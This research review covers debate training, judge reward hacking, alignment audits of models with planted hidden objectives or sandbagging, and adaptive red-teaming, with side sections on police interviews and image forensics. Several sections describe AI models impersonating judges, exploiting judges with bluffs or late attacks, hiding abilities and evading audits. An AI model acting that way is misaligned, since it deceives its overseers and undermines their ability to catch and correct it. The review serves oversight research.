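Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used this measure to test whether a critic protects the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a frozen copy of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

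The team compared four arrangements:

- With no critic, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
- With one critique, Bob reads the solution and criticizes it before the judge decides.
- With a critique and a reply, Alice also answers Bob before the judge decides.
- With verified rewards, a program compares Alice's answer with the true one. This shows roughly how much the model could learn from perfect feedback.

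Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions. Each reasons in private, and the judge sees only what they choose to write. The judge gives eight verdicts on every exchange. If six favor Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily. Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then declined. She had learned to impersonate the judge or Bob in comments within her solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

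With one critique, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Arrangement | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| No critic | 72.6% |
| One critique | 74.7% |
| Verified rewards | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between an unaided judge and perfect feedback. The gain is only two percentage points, and it comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with verified rewards. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

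The results after the peak matter more in practice. The researchers could find the peak only because they knew the true answers. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, and with no critic, training too long would make the model worse.

Debate training took longer, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. The team tested saved versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob and did not find the endless cycling that Barnes and colleagues feared, in which each side keeps changing strategy to beat the other. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%, with no clear improvement in either after that.

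The team also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The team calls this a relatively mild test, and it provides little evidence about models that have learned to deceive.

Two ways of protecting the judge without using a critic failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, reward hacking began sooner. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

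### Tricks that carry over to new problems

The model trained with verified rewards did much better on its training problems than on new ones. With an LLM judge, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller, which may be a bad sign. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some.

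Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, interpret a similar result more favorably. They evolved instructions for debaters over 20 generations, selecting them either for winning debates or for helping the judge find the truth. The gap between training and test accuracy was up to 13.94% smaller when they selected for persuasion, and test accuracy was at least as good. They take this as evidence of more transferable reasoning. In one of their runs, however, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations, so a small gap doesn't show by itself whether skill at reasoning or at deception has carried over.

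### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob earns more whenever the judge turns against Alice, even if she is right. In early runs with no limit on length, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. This kept the game balanced but left Bob little room to explain a subtle error. They think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules impose similar restrictions on the players.

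In most runs, Bob's prompt told him to be honest and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, when he behaved the same way as a Bob told to attack. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems.

In a smaller study, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder problems in a standard mathematics set. The judge was either an eight-billion-parameter Llama model or the Qwen model itself. In the longer version of the debate, the prover gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the prover replied, and the critic spoke last. A 100-step training run would include about 51,000 debates and cost about $250.

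With the Llama judge, the prover's accuracy rose more than without a critic but less than with verified rewards. In the longer version, however, the judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed with the prover at first and then attacked in its final turn, when the prover could no longer answer. The Qwen judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly.

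The prover could improve even if the judge rejects most correct solutions, because training compares the prover's attempts at the same problem with one another. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions score higher on average, so training favors them.

This judge rejects 80% of true claims, however well the prover defends them. A verifier who has to decide whether to believe a particular claim can't accept that, though a developer who only wants a better problem solver might.

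Wells and colleagues present their results as an illustration. The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had nearly mastered the problems before training and was allowed only a little reasoning. The two studies also used different judges and rules, so the word limits may not be the only reason the DeepMind judge held up better.

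### Does the critic need training?

If a fixed critic works as well as a trained one, developers could avoid teaching Bob to exploit the judge. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested this without training any models. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. These roughly 52,500 texts cost about $500. A weaker judge then estimated from each exchange how likely the solution was to be right.

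The researchers imitate a prover that has adapted to the judge by choosing the highest-scoring of ten solutions, and an adapted critic by choosing the critique that lowers the score most. This lets them strengthen either side separately, which is hard to do in a training run.

The experiments used 28 problems in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs written in Lean. Choosing solutions by score alone raised the scores on the programming problems but made the chosen solutions less accurate, while on the puzzles the same method improved accuracy by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critique raised accuracy on the programming problems and the proofs. Choosing the most damaging critique added almost nothing on average.

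A follow-up analysis, posted as a comment, found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot. Picking the harshest of those critiques helped little, except on programming problems with replies. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining several opinions.

This seems to conflict with the DeepMind study. In its preliminary runs, a ready-made critic that did not train with Alice gave no improvement over having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to train too. The results may differ because choosing among ten solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than a full training run does. Choosing can't produce a trick that the original model would almost never try, and it starts over on each problem, whereas a prover in training has time to learn what a fixed critic regularly misses. But the DeepMind team reports few details of these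 runs, and neither study settles the question.

A persuasive critique may prove little, as one programming problem shows. In a small version of the problem, a walker starts on the middle of three dots in a row and at each step moves to a random neighboring dot. The task is to find the average number of steps it takes to visit both ends. The answer is five, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four steps on average. The solution under review used a formula that gives six.

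The weaker of two critiques miscalculated the answer as six and concluded that the formula was right by accident, and the judge then gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The stronger critique miscalculated the answer as four and concluded that the formula had failed, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Gould and colleagues count this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail on that input, though the critique that exposed the failure also got the answer wrong.

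### When a critic helps an untrained judge

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly help judges answer hard questions about passages they had not read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues got better results with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 as the debater.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had stronger models debate questions about science-fiction stories. The judges couldn't read the stories, but the debaters could show them verified quotations. With two answers to choose from, the judges were right this often:

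| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A lone adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. More persuasive debaters made the language-model judge more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made it less accurate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said the judge had been too easy to exploit because it agreed with a lone adviser about 90% of the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained both a better-calibrated judge and the debaters. The judge again became more accurate as the debaters improved, while lone advisers gave no significant gain.

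Those judges couldn't see the story, so debaters could help them just by quoting it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and in six of them the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Judges still did better with a debate than with a lone adviser. But on these six tasks, a judge weaker than the debaters did little or no better with a debate than by answering alone.

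In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They say a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims for itself.

They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and grid puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a second copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done some checking of its own.

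| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

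The small changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. In both of those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge tended to summarize what the critic said without testing it. In the first three pairs, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers.

Every debater in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose critiques didn't help, so that advantage alone was not enough to make critiques useful. More argument from the prover's side didn't replace a critic either. Adding a second independent adviser brought no significant gain with the two larger Qwen models.

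Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the study can't show what happens when only one fails. The size of the benefit also depended on the wording of the instructions. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points.

The DeepMind study suggests that the second condition may be hard to meet. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train Bob while keeping Alice frozen. Bob learned to tell Alice's right solutions from the wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The team wasn't sure whether the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

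### Should the challenged side get to reply?

A reply lets an honest prover correct a false objection, but it also gives a dishonest one another chance to persuade the judge. The experiments disagree about whether it helps:

| Study | Extra speeches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Three rounds instead of one, untrained debaters | No significant effect |
| Elasky and colleagues | Further speeches by both sides, untrained debaters | Same verdict in 94–99% of debates where a critic helped |
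| Gould and colleagues | Reply by the prover, best of many samples | Better on programming and puzzles, worse on Lean proofs |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Reply by the prover, trained debaters, normal judge | No advantage in preliminary runs |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Reply by the prover, trained debaters, weakened judge | More reliable judge and a more accurate prover |

For the last row, the DeepMind team removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, which left the judge barely able to solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, reward hacking began quickly. One critique slowed it, and adding Alice's reply slowed it further. With the reply, Alice became nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and one critique.

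The critics in these studies had different incentives. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the prover, and its errors were usually endorsements of bad answers, so there were few false objections to answer. A commenter on their post *When does debate help a weak judge* called the arrangement "a scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues conceded that it was not adversarial. By contrast, the Bob who trained against the weakened judge bluffed constantly, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem. Alice could expose these bluffs in a reply, although her replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

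Further rounds also help only if the judge still has room to improve. The normal DeepMind judge already held up well with one critique. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, after the critic's first statement, judges that benefited from a critic scored within three points of the critic's own score, so later speeches could add little.

On the Lean proofs, the reply raised the prover's chance of winning but made its chosen proofs less accurate. Letting the prover reason longer before it answered helped more than debate did. This may be because a Lean proof either passes the proof checker or fails, and a judge can't easily test a confident defense of a faulty proof by reading.

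The last speaker may have an advantage whatever it says. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral and other subjective questions. When debaters took turns, the judge significantly favored the second speaker in five of six model pairings. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in judge accuracy between taking turns and speaking at the same time, so this advantage may depend on the judge or the kind of question.

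In the DeepMind debates, adding a reply also meant that Alice spoke last instead of Bob, and some of the reply's benefit could have come from that change. Wells and colleagues, whose critic learned to save its attack for the end, suggest having both sides give their final statements at the same time.

On this evidence, a reply is most useful when the critic gains from false objections and the judge is too weak to catch them. If the critic is free to agree and the judge checks the critic's claims, one critique without a reply gives most of the benefit with less work.

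### Flaws that neither side can locate

None of these experiments used tasks designed so that a wrong argument contains a flaw neither debater can find, nor did Hannah Guan and Hou's attempt to train prover-estimator debaters. A faulty program fails on some input, and a wrong puzzle solution has a wrong cell, so a sufficiently capable critic can point to the error.

Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their protocol, because the theory assumes a different debate structure and specific limits on computation. That explains why their results don't bear on the problem, but it doesn't show that their protocol would avoid it, since a critic limited to a single statement still has to know what is wrong with the argument.

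The DeepMind experiment also differs from the debate theory. In the prime-counting game, finding one false count was enough to decide the debate. In the experiment, the judge ruled on whether Alice's final answer was right, and an answer can be right even if one step is wrong, so a judge that learned of a mistake might still have to solve the problem itself.

The closest thing to an unfindable flaw in the study by Gould and colleagues came from a programming problem. The solution searched for the cheapest mix of two machines by repeatedly discarding a third of the possible range, which is safe only if the cost keeps falling up to some point and then keeps rising. The critic objected that rounding could break this pattern, but the program gave the right answer on both examples the critic tried, so the critic could only assert that some larger case would fail.

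The critic was right that the program was faulty, but even its most persuasive critiques contained no working counterexample. On this problem, choosing stronger critiques made the prover's selected solutions less accurate. A better critic could have found a failing input by testing more cases, but in Barnes and Christiano's factoring example, even a Bob as capable as Alice can't find the false step. An experiment on that problem would have to train both sides on tasks where arguments with such hidden flaws exist and see whether Alice learns to make them.

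## Investigations in which the suspect adapts to the evidence

In most of the debate experiments, the critic states its objection at the first opportunity. A detective who has a suspect's fingerprints can instead ask him to describe his day before she mentions them. He then has to decide what to say without knowing what evidence she has. If she mentioned the fingerprints first, he could invent an innocent explanation that fits them.

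Psychologists at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden developed an interview method called the strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer gets a detailed account from the suspect before revealing the evidence. This loosely commits the suspect, who can still reinterpret the account but can't take it back unnoticed.

### A theft from a briefcase

*Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005) describes an experiment in which some college students stole money from a briefcase in a store, while others went there on an innocent errand that required them to touch the briefcase. Witnesses had seen both groups in the store, and both groups had left fingerprints on the briefcase, so this evidence alone could not show who was guilty.

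When the interviewers revealed this evidence at the start, thieves and innocent students mentioned it equally often in their accounts and rarely contradicted it. When the interviewers waited until the end, the thieves were more likely to leave out the store and the briefcase, and to deny the facts when asked directly. Other students then watched the recordings and judged who was lying, and were right a little over 60% of the time with late disclosure and a little over 40% with early disclosure.

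Hartwig and her colleagues then taught a fuller version of the method to 41 police trainees in about three hours:

1. Before the interview, pick out the facts in the case file that might incriminate the suspect, and plan questions about them.
2. Ask the suspect for an account in his own words, without mentioning any evidence.
3. Ask specific questions that cover the evidence without revealing it. If a witness saw his car near the scene, ask whether he owns a car, what it looks like and where he drove it that day.
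4. Reveal the evidence at the end and compare it with what he has said.

Another 41 trainees interviewed in whatever way they liked. Each trainee questioned one mock suspect and decided whether to believe him.

| Interviewers | Liars they believed | Truth-tellers they believed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 3 of 21 (14%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Untrained | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The trained interviewers were right in 85% of cases and the untrained ones in 56%. In the terms used for proofs, training both lowered the false-pass rate and raised completeness, whereas simply being more suspicious would have led interviewers to believe fewer liars and fewer truth-tellers. With only 41 interviews, though, the trained group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%.

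Experience did not have the same effect. In another of Hartwig's experiments, 30 criminal investigators with an average of almost 22 years in the police interviewed suspects in their own way. They were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

The liars didn't seem to notice the trap. About 42% of those who faced a trained interviewer expected her to believe them, three times as many as she actually believed.

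### Revealing one fact in steps

An interviewer can also reveal a single piece of evidence gradually, making the claim more precise or naming a stronger source at each step. In an example from *Verbal Lie Detection*, she first tells the suspect that the police have information that he recently visited the central station. She ends by telling him that camera footage shows him collecting a package from a deposit box there at 7:30 p.m. on 24 August.

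Suppose a suspect has said that he stayed at home, but the interviewer has footage of him at a station. When the interviewer first hints at this evidence, the suspect can repeat his account, which the footage will later contradict, or he can say he now remembers passing through the station, which fits the footage but contradicts his first account. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* notes that liars often make such changes when they begin to suspect that the interviewer has evidence, and that they do so more than truth-tellers. The change itself can therefore be a sign of deception.

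However, *Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which most liars stuck to their original story. With such liars, the interviewer has to rely on contradictions between their story and the evidence.

### How well the results have held up

Later tests of the training found smaller benefits. Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Interrogation*, cite a study of American interviewers in which trained interviewers were right 65% of the time and untrained ones 43%. They suggest that experienced officers may be harder to teach because they already have their own way of interviewing. Their group includes two of the method's originators, and their overview is favorable to it.

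Li and colleagues had 78 people with no police background interview mock suspects. Some had first read instructions about the method, and some had also practiced on two AI suspects. Those who practiced judged the suspects more accurately than people with no training and wrongly accused no truth-tellers. Their advantage over people who had only read the instructions was not robust. The AI suspects followed simplified rules for how liars and truth-tellers typically behave, so practicing on them may not prepare interviewers for a liar who behaves differently.

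*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) combines the experiments on timing and finds that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually rather than early. The review also finds signs that small studies reported larger effects, which can happen when those with disappointing results go unpublished, and it urges considerable caution about the size of some effects.

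Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, list effect sizes of 1.06 and 1.72 standard deviations from two meta-analyses. These are large, but even with a difference of 1.06, a random member of the lower group would outscore a random member of the higher group about 23% of the time if the scores follow a bell curve. Brennen and Magnussen still consider the method by far the most promising one that people can use. Competing methods look for signs of lying in how a person talks or behaves, and people who use them are right about 54% of the time.

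The method requires reliable evidence from another source, but that evidence can be wrong. If a witness is mistaken, an honest suspect will contradict the witness and can look like a liar. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* found no earlier publications on what happens when interviewers unknowingly present false information. Innocent suspects sometimes contradict correct evidence too, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt.

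### Suspects who know the method

A guilty suspect who doesn't know what evidence the police have must weigh the risk of admitting a fact against the risk of being caught denying it. Suppose that admitting he was in the store raises his chance of conviction by 20 percentage points, while denying it raises the chance by 60 points if the police can prove he was there and by nothing if they can't. Denial is then the better choice if he thinks the chance that they can prove it is below one in three.

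If the interviewer discloses the evidence early, the suspect learns which facts he has to admit. With late disclosure he has to guess, and an interviewer who seems to know little encourages him to deny facts that the evidence can prove. But a suspect who has heard of late disclosure knows that an interviewer who mentions no evidence may still have some, so he has more reason to admit being in the store and invent an errand to explain it.

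*Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015) reports an experiment in which some mock suspects learned before the interview which tactics to expect. The guilty ones planned differently and volunteered more than guilty suspects who had not been told, but the change was fairly small, and overall they remained less forthcoming than innocent suspects. Someone who had been through many such interviews, or had heard from others how theirs went, might adapt better than these suspects, who had only a briefing.

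Liars can also do more than admit or deny. *Do Suspects Use the Counter-Interrogation Strategies They Say They Use?* identified fifteen strategies among 299 guilty mock suspects, including staying close to the truth and giving the evidence an innocent meaning. If a thief admits touching the briefcase but says he was moving it out of the way, his account fits the fingerprints as well as an innocent student's does. Comparing his account with the evidence no longer helps, so the interviewer needs something else to check, such as whether anyone saw him move it.

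A newer version of the method treats such concessions as useful. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* (Luke and Granhag, 2023) describes it as an extension of the original in which the interviewer points out each conflict between the suspect's account and the evidence as the interview goes on. This is meant to persuade the suspect that holding back makes him look guilty, so that he reveals more. The interviewer gives up some chances to catch him in a contradiction but may gain information that advances the investigation.

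Every interview technique fails if the suspect says nothing, so Li and colleagues told their mock suspects that they could not remain silent or answer "no comment". A verifier in an interactive proof can reject a prover who refuses to answer, but in many countries a court can't convict a suspect for staying silent.

### The forger and the examiner

A forger can't alter a photograph after she hands it over, and an examiner may still have the file years later, when better tests exist. But she can study existing tests beforehand. If she has a copy of a detector, she can keep altering the picture in private until it passes, much as a cheating prover can search for a claim whose hash gives an easy challenge.

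How much a forger gains by adapting to the evidence depends on how far she can alter the picture. Suppose camera A leaves a faint noise mark in 50% of a photo's pixels and camera B in 30%, and the forger wants to pass off a photo from camera B as one from camera A. She can add marks, but changing more than 10% of the pixels would visibly damage the picture, so she can raise the share of marked pixels only to about 40%.

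In a photo of a million pixels, chance moves camera A's share by only about 0.05 percentage points. If the examiner rejects everything below 49.8%, he will wrongly reject fewer than one genuine photo in 30,000 and catch practically every forgery. He can even publish the test, because the forger can't reach 49.8% within her limit, whichever pixels she changes and whatever software she uses. If she could change 20% of the pixels without visible damage, she could match camera A exactly, and the test would be useless.

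The examiner also needs enough pixels. If he has only a 100-pixel fragment, he has to lower the cut-off to 30% to keep wrongful rejections as rare as before. A forger who raises the share of marks by ten points will then fail the test only about once in 100 attempts.

Mauro Barni and Benedetta Tondi's *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (2014) analyzes contests of this kind as games in which each side chooses its strategy without knowing the other's choice, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Because real players may never settle into an equilibrium, Barni and Tondi prefer a dominant strategy, which is the best choice whatever the other side does. In the camera example, the examiner's dominant strategy is to set the cut-off as close to 50% as his tolerance for wrongful rejections allows.

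Analyzing only one kind of forgery gives a weaker guarantee. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013) criticizes earlier work that fixed the attacker's strategy in advance and used game theory only to find the best settings for the attack and the test.

The outcome also depends on what each side knows. The simplest games assume that both know exactly how genuine photos behave. In practice, the examiner must learn this from examples, and in *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017) the adversary can tamper with those too. If a tenth of the examiner's reference photos secretly came from camera B, he would estimate camera A's share at 48% instead of 50%, and the forger would have to change about 18% of the pixels instead of 20%.

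An AI-generated image has no original that it must stay close to, so the 10% limit has no obvious counterpart. The examiner may also have to describe real photographs in general instead of the output of one camera. Without the limit and a single camera to describe, the argument for the cut-off fails, and a detector's success with forgeries from older generators doesn't limit its error rate with forgeries from a new one.

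### Looking for a hidden objective in a language model

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another team tries to find out what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, in which three of four teams discovered the hidden objective.

One model and four teams are too few to show which methods of investigation work best, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess when asked. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right.

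| What the auditor could use | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus internal adjustments meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

More information didn't always help. The auditor sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for a clue, or saw a clue and drew no conclusion from it. Records of test conversations helped it detect some behaviors but made it worse at detecting others. With chat alone, it detected a model's promotion of animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With the records, it detected the promotion in 37 and the deference in 41.

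The best tool's success came mostly from models that had learned their behavior by reading documents about it. With these models, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behavior, and hardly at all if those models had also had the stronger training against confessing. An auditor's success rate on planted objectives therefore depends heavily on the method used to plant them.

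### Accusing innocent models

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behavior, so the auditor could not falsely accuse a model that had none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests an ordinary Llama model with no planted behavior. The auditor could answer "no hidden quirk" but did so only 49% or 53% of the time, depending on the model's instructions. Otherwise it usually described a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model.

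Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and an auditor finds it 58% of the time but also accuses half of the innocent models. Out of 100 models, the auditor would rightly accuse about six and wrongly accuse 45. The two rates come from different auditors and tests, but the example shows why a high success rate on guilty models isn't enough.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models for auditors to examine. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid an ability during certain tests. The team deliberately included three innocent models, which performed normally but had odd habits that might look suspicious. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three innocent ones.

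In a second phase, the auditors spent another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

Training on one correct worked example from a test brought every sandbagging model up to its full performance on that test. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement was poor evidence of sandbagging. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to determine whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now, although their models' hidden abilities may have been easier to bring out than those of a model that had its own reasons for underperforming.

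### Could the audited model adapt?

In these games, the models did not learn from the audits. Taylor and colleagues kept the same five models through both phases. The AuditBench models had been trained to resist questions like the auditor's, but that training ended before the audit began.

A model can adapt within a single conversation, since each reply depends on the questions so far. But the auditor can start a new conversation, in which the model has no record of the last one. This gives her much the same power as questioning a saved copy of a debater. She would lose this advantage if the model kept a memory between conversations, or if its developer trained it on the results of earlier audits.

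Developers can also adapt by designing models with particular audit methods in mind. Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, found that current methods can produce confident but wrong conclusions about a model with a deceptive strategy aimed at those methods. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who see only a model's replies can miss a loyalty confined to narrow circumstances. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that even finished records of research projects, which can't react to an auditor, can be hard to judge.

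### What to reveal, and how to keep score

The three kinds of investigator have different things to hold back, and only the detective faces an opponent who remembers the whole exchange.

| | Suspect interview | Media forensics | Model audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the investigator can hold back | Evidence from other sources | How the detector works | Her suspicions and planned questions |
| When the other side can learn it | Late in the interview, or in steps | Before making the forgery, if the detector is public | During a conversation, until the auditor starts a new one |
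| When the other side can still adapt | Throughout the interview | Until it submits the file | During a conversation, and in any later training |
| Who knows the truth | The experimenter, if the crime is staged | Whoever made the test images | The team that planted the behavior |

Outside experiments, investigators often don't learn whether their judgments were correct. In Hartwig's example, customs officers find out whether they were right about the travelers they search, but not about those they wave through. An officer who catches a smuggler by luck may also conclude that he was looking for the right signs. Like an officer who waves a traveler through, an auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model doesn't learn whether he missed something.

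An auditor could measure her success rate by mixing in models with planted objectives, but these may not resemble models that acquired their objectives by accident. Taylor and colleagues think that models trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than ones that began doing so by accident, because they don't need to reason about it in writing. A model that does reason about its strategy might reveal it, or might notice what the auditors are doing and resist.

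## Testing a safeguard with an attacker who adapts

In red-teaming, the investigators play the attacker, unlike in an auditing game. They try to get a false claim past a finished protocol, or a forbidden request past a safeguard such as a filter on an AI system, so that its owner learns of weaknesses before someone exploits them.

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to run a fixed list of attacks, often ones that worked on other systems, and report the share that succeed. Anyone can repeat such a test, but it leaves out a real attacker's ability to learn from failed attacks.

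### What 300 failures show

Suppose a tester draws 300 attacks at random from a large library, and none succeeds. If 1% of the library worked, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the library works.

This bound doesn't cover attacks outside the library. The conference program, for example, tests 990 of 1,000 requirements. Suppose every schedule in the library double-books a speaker, which breaks one of 400 requirements, and the program happens to test all 400. Every attack then fails, and 30,000 attempts would reveal no more about the ten gaps than 300 did. An attacker who stops double-booking speakers after a few rejections and tries the other 600 requirements one by one finds a gap after about 55 attempts on average.

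Adaptive attempts are also harder to count. If one attacker makes 300 attempts, each shaped by the last, they count as one campaign, not 300 independent draws. If ten red-teamers each work for a week and all fail, the same calculation, with ten in place of 300, shows only that the next red-teamer's chance of success is at most 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 red-teamers, all of them failing, and it would still apply only to similar people with a week to spend.

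### The record with image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers learned from a long series of failed defenses that a safeguard should be tested against an attacker who adapts to it. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Many groups published defenses after testing them only against fixed and fairly weak attacks, and other researchers soon broke those defenses.

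Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one leading conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker who knew how they worked. Once the three researchers had adapted their tests to each defense, six failed completely and one failed partly. These are some of the results, as the share of altered pictures that the classifier still labeled correctly:

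| Defense | Developers' own test | Adapted test |
|---|---|---|
| Resizes and pads each picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleans each picture with a second network | 46% | 9% |
| Recodes the colors and trains on altered pictures | 80% | 30% |

Standard attack programs improve a picture step by step, using the classifier's own calculations as a guide. Seven of the nine defenses left these programs stuck without useful guidance, an effect that Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Pictures that fool the classifier still existed, and a program designed with the defense in mind could find them. The developers of the first defense in the table had dismissed a stronger test as "computationally impossible".

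The third defense shows another problem with weak testing. It added the color recoding to an existing method that trains a classifier on altered pictures. In the adapted tests, the older method alone kept 47% accuracy, so the addition had made the classifier worse. Its developers had trained it against a weak attack, and it did not learn to resist a stronger one.

The older method was one of the two defenses whose claims held up. Their developers had tested both with strong attacks before publication, and as a result the other defense's claims were much more modest than its rivals'.

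Testing habits then improved. Developers tested almost no new defenses against adapted attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. To see whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked 13 recent defenses from three leading conferences. They got past all 13, although the developers of almost all had tried adapted attacks. Every group of developers that replied agreed that the team's attacks worked.

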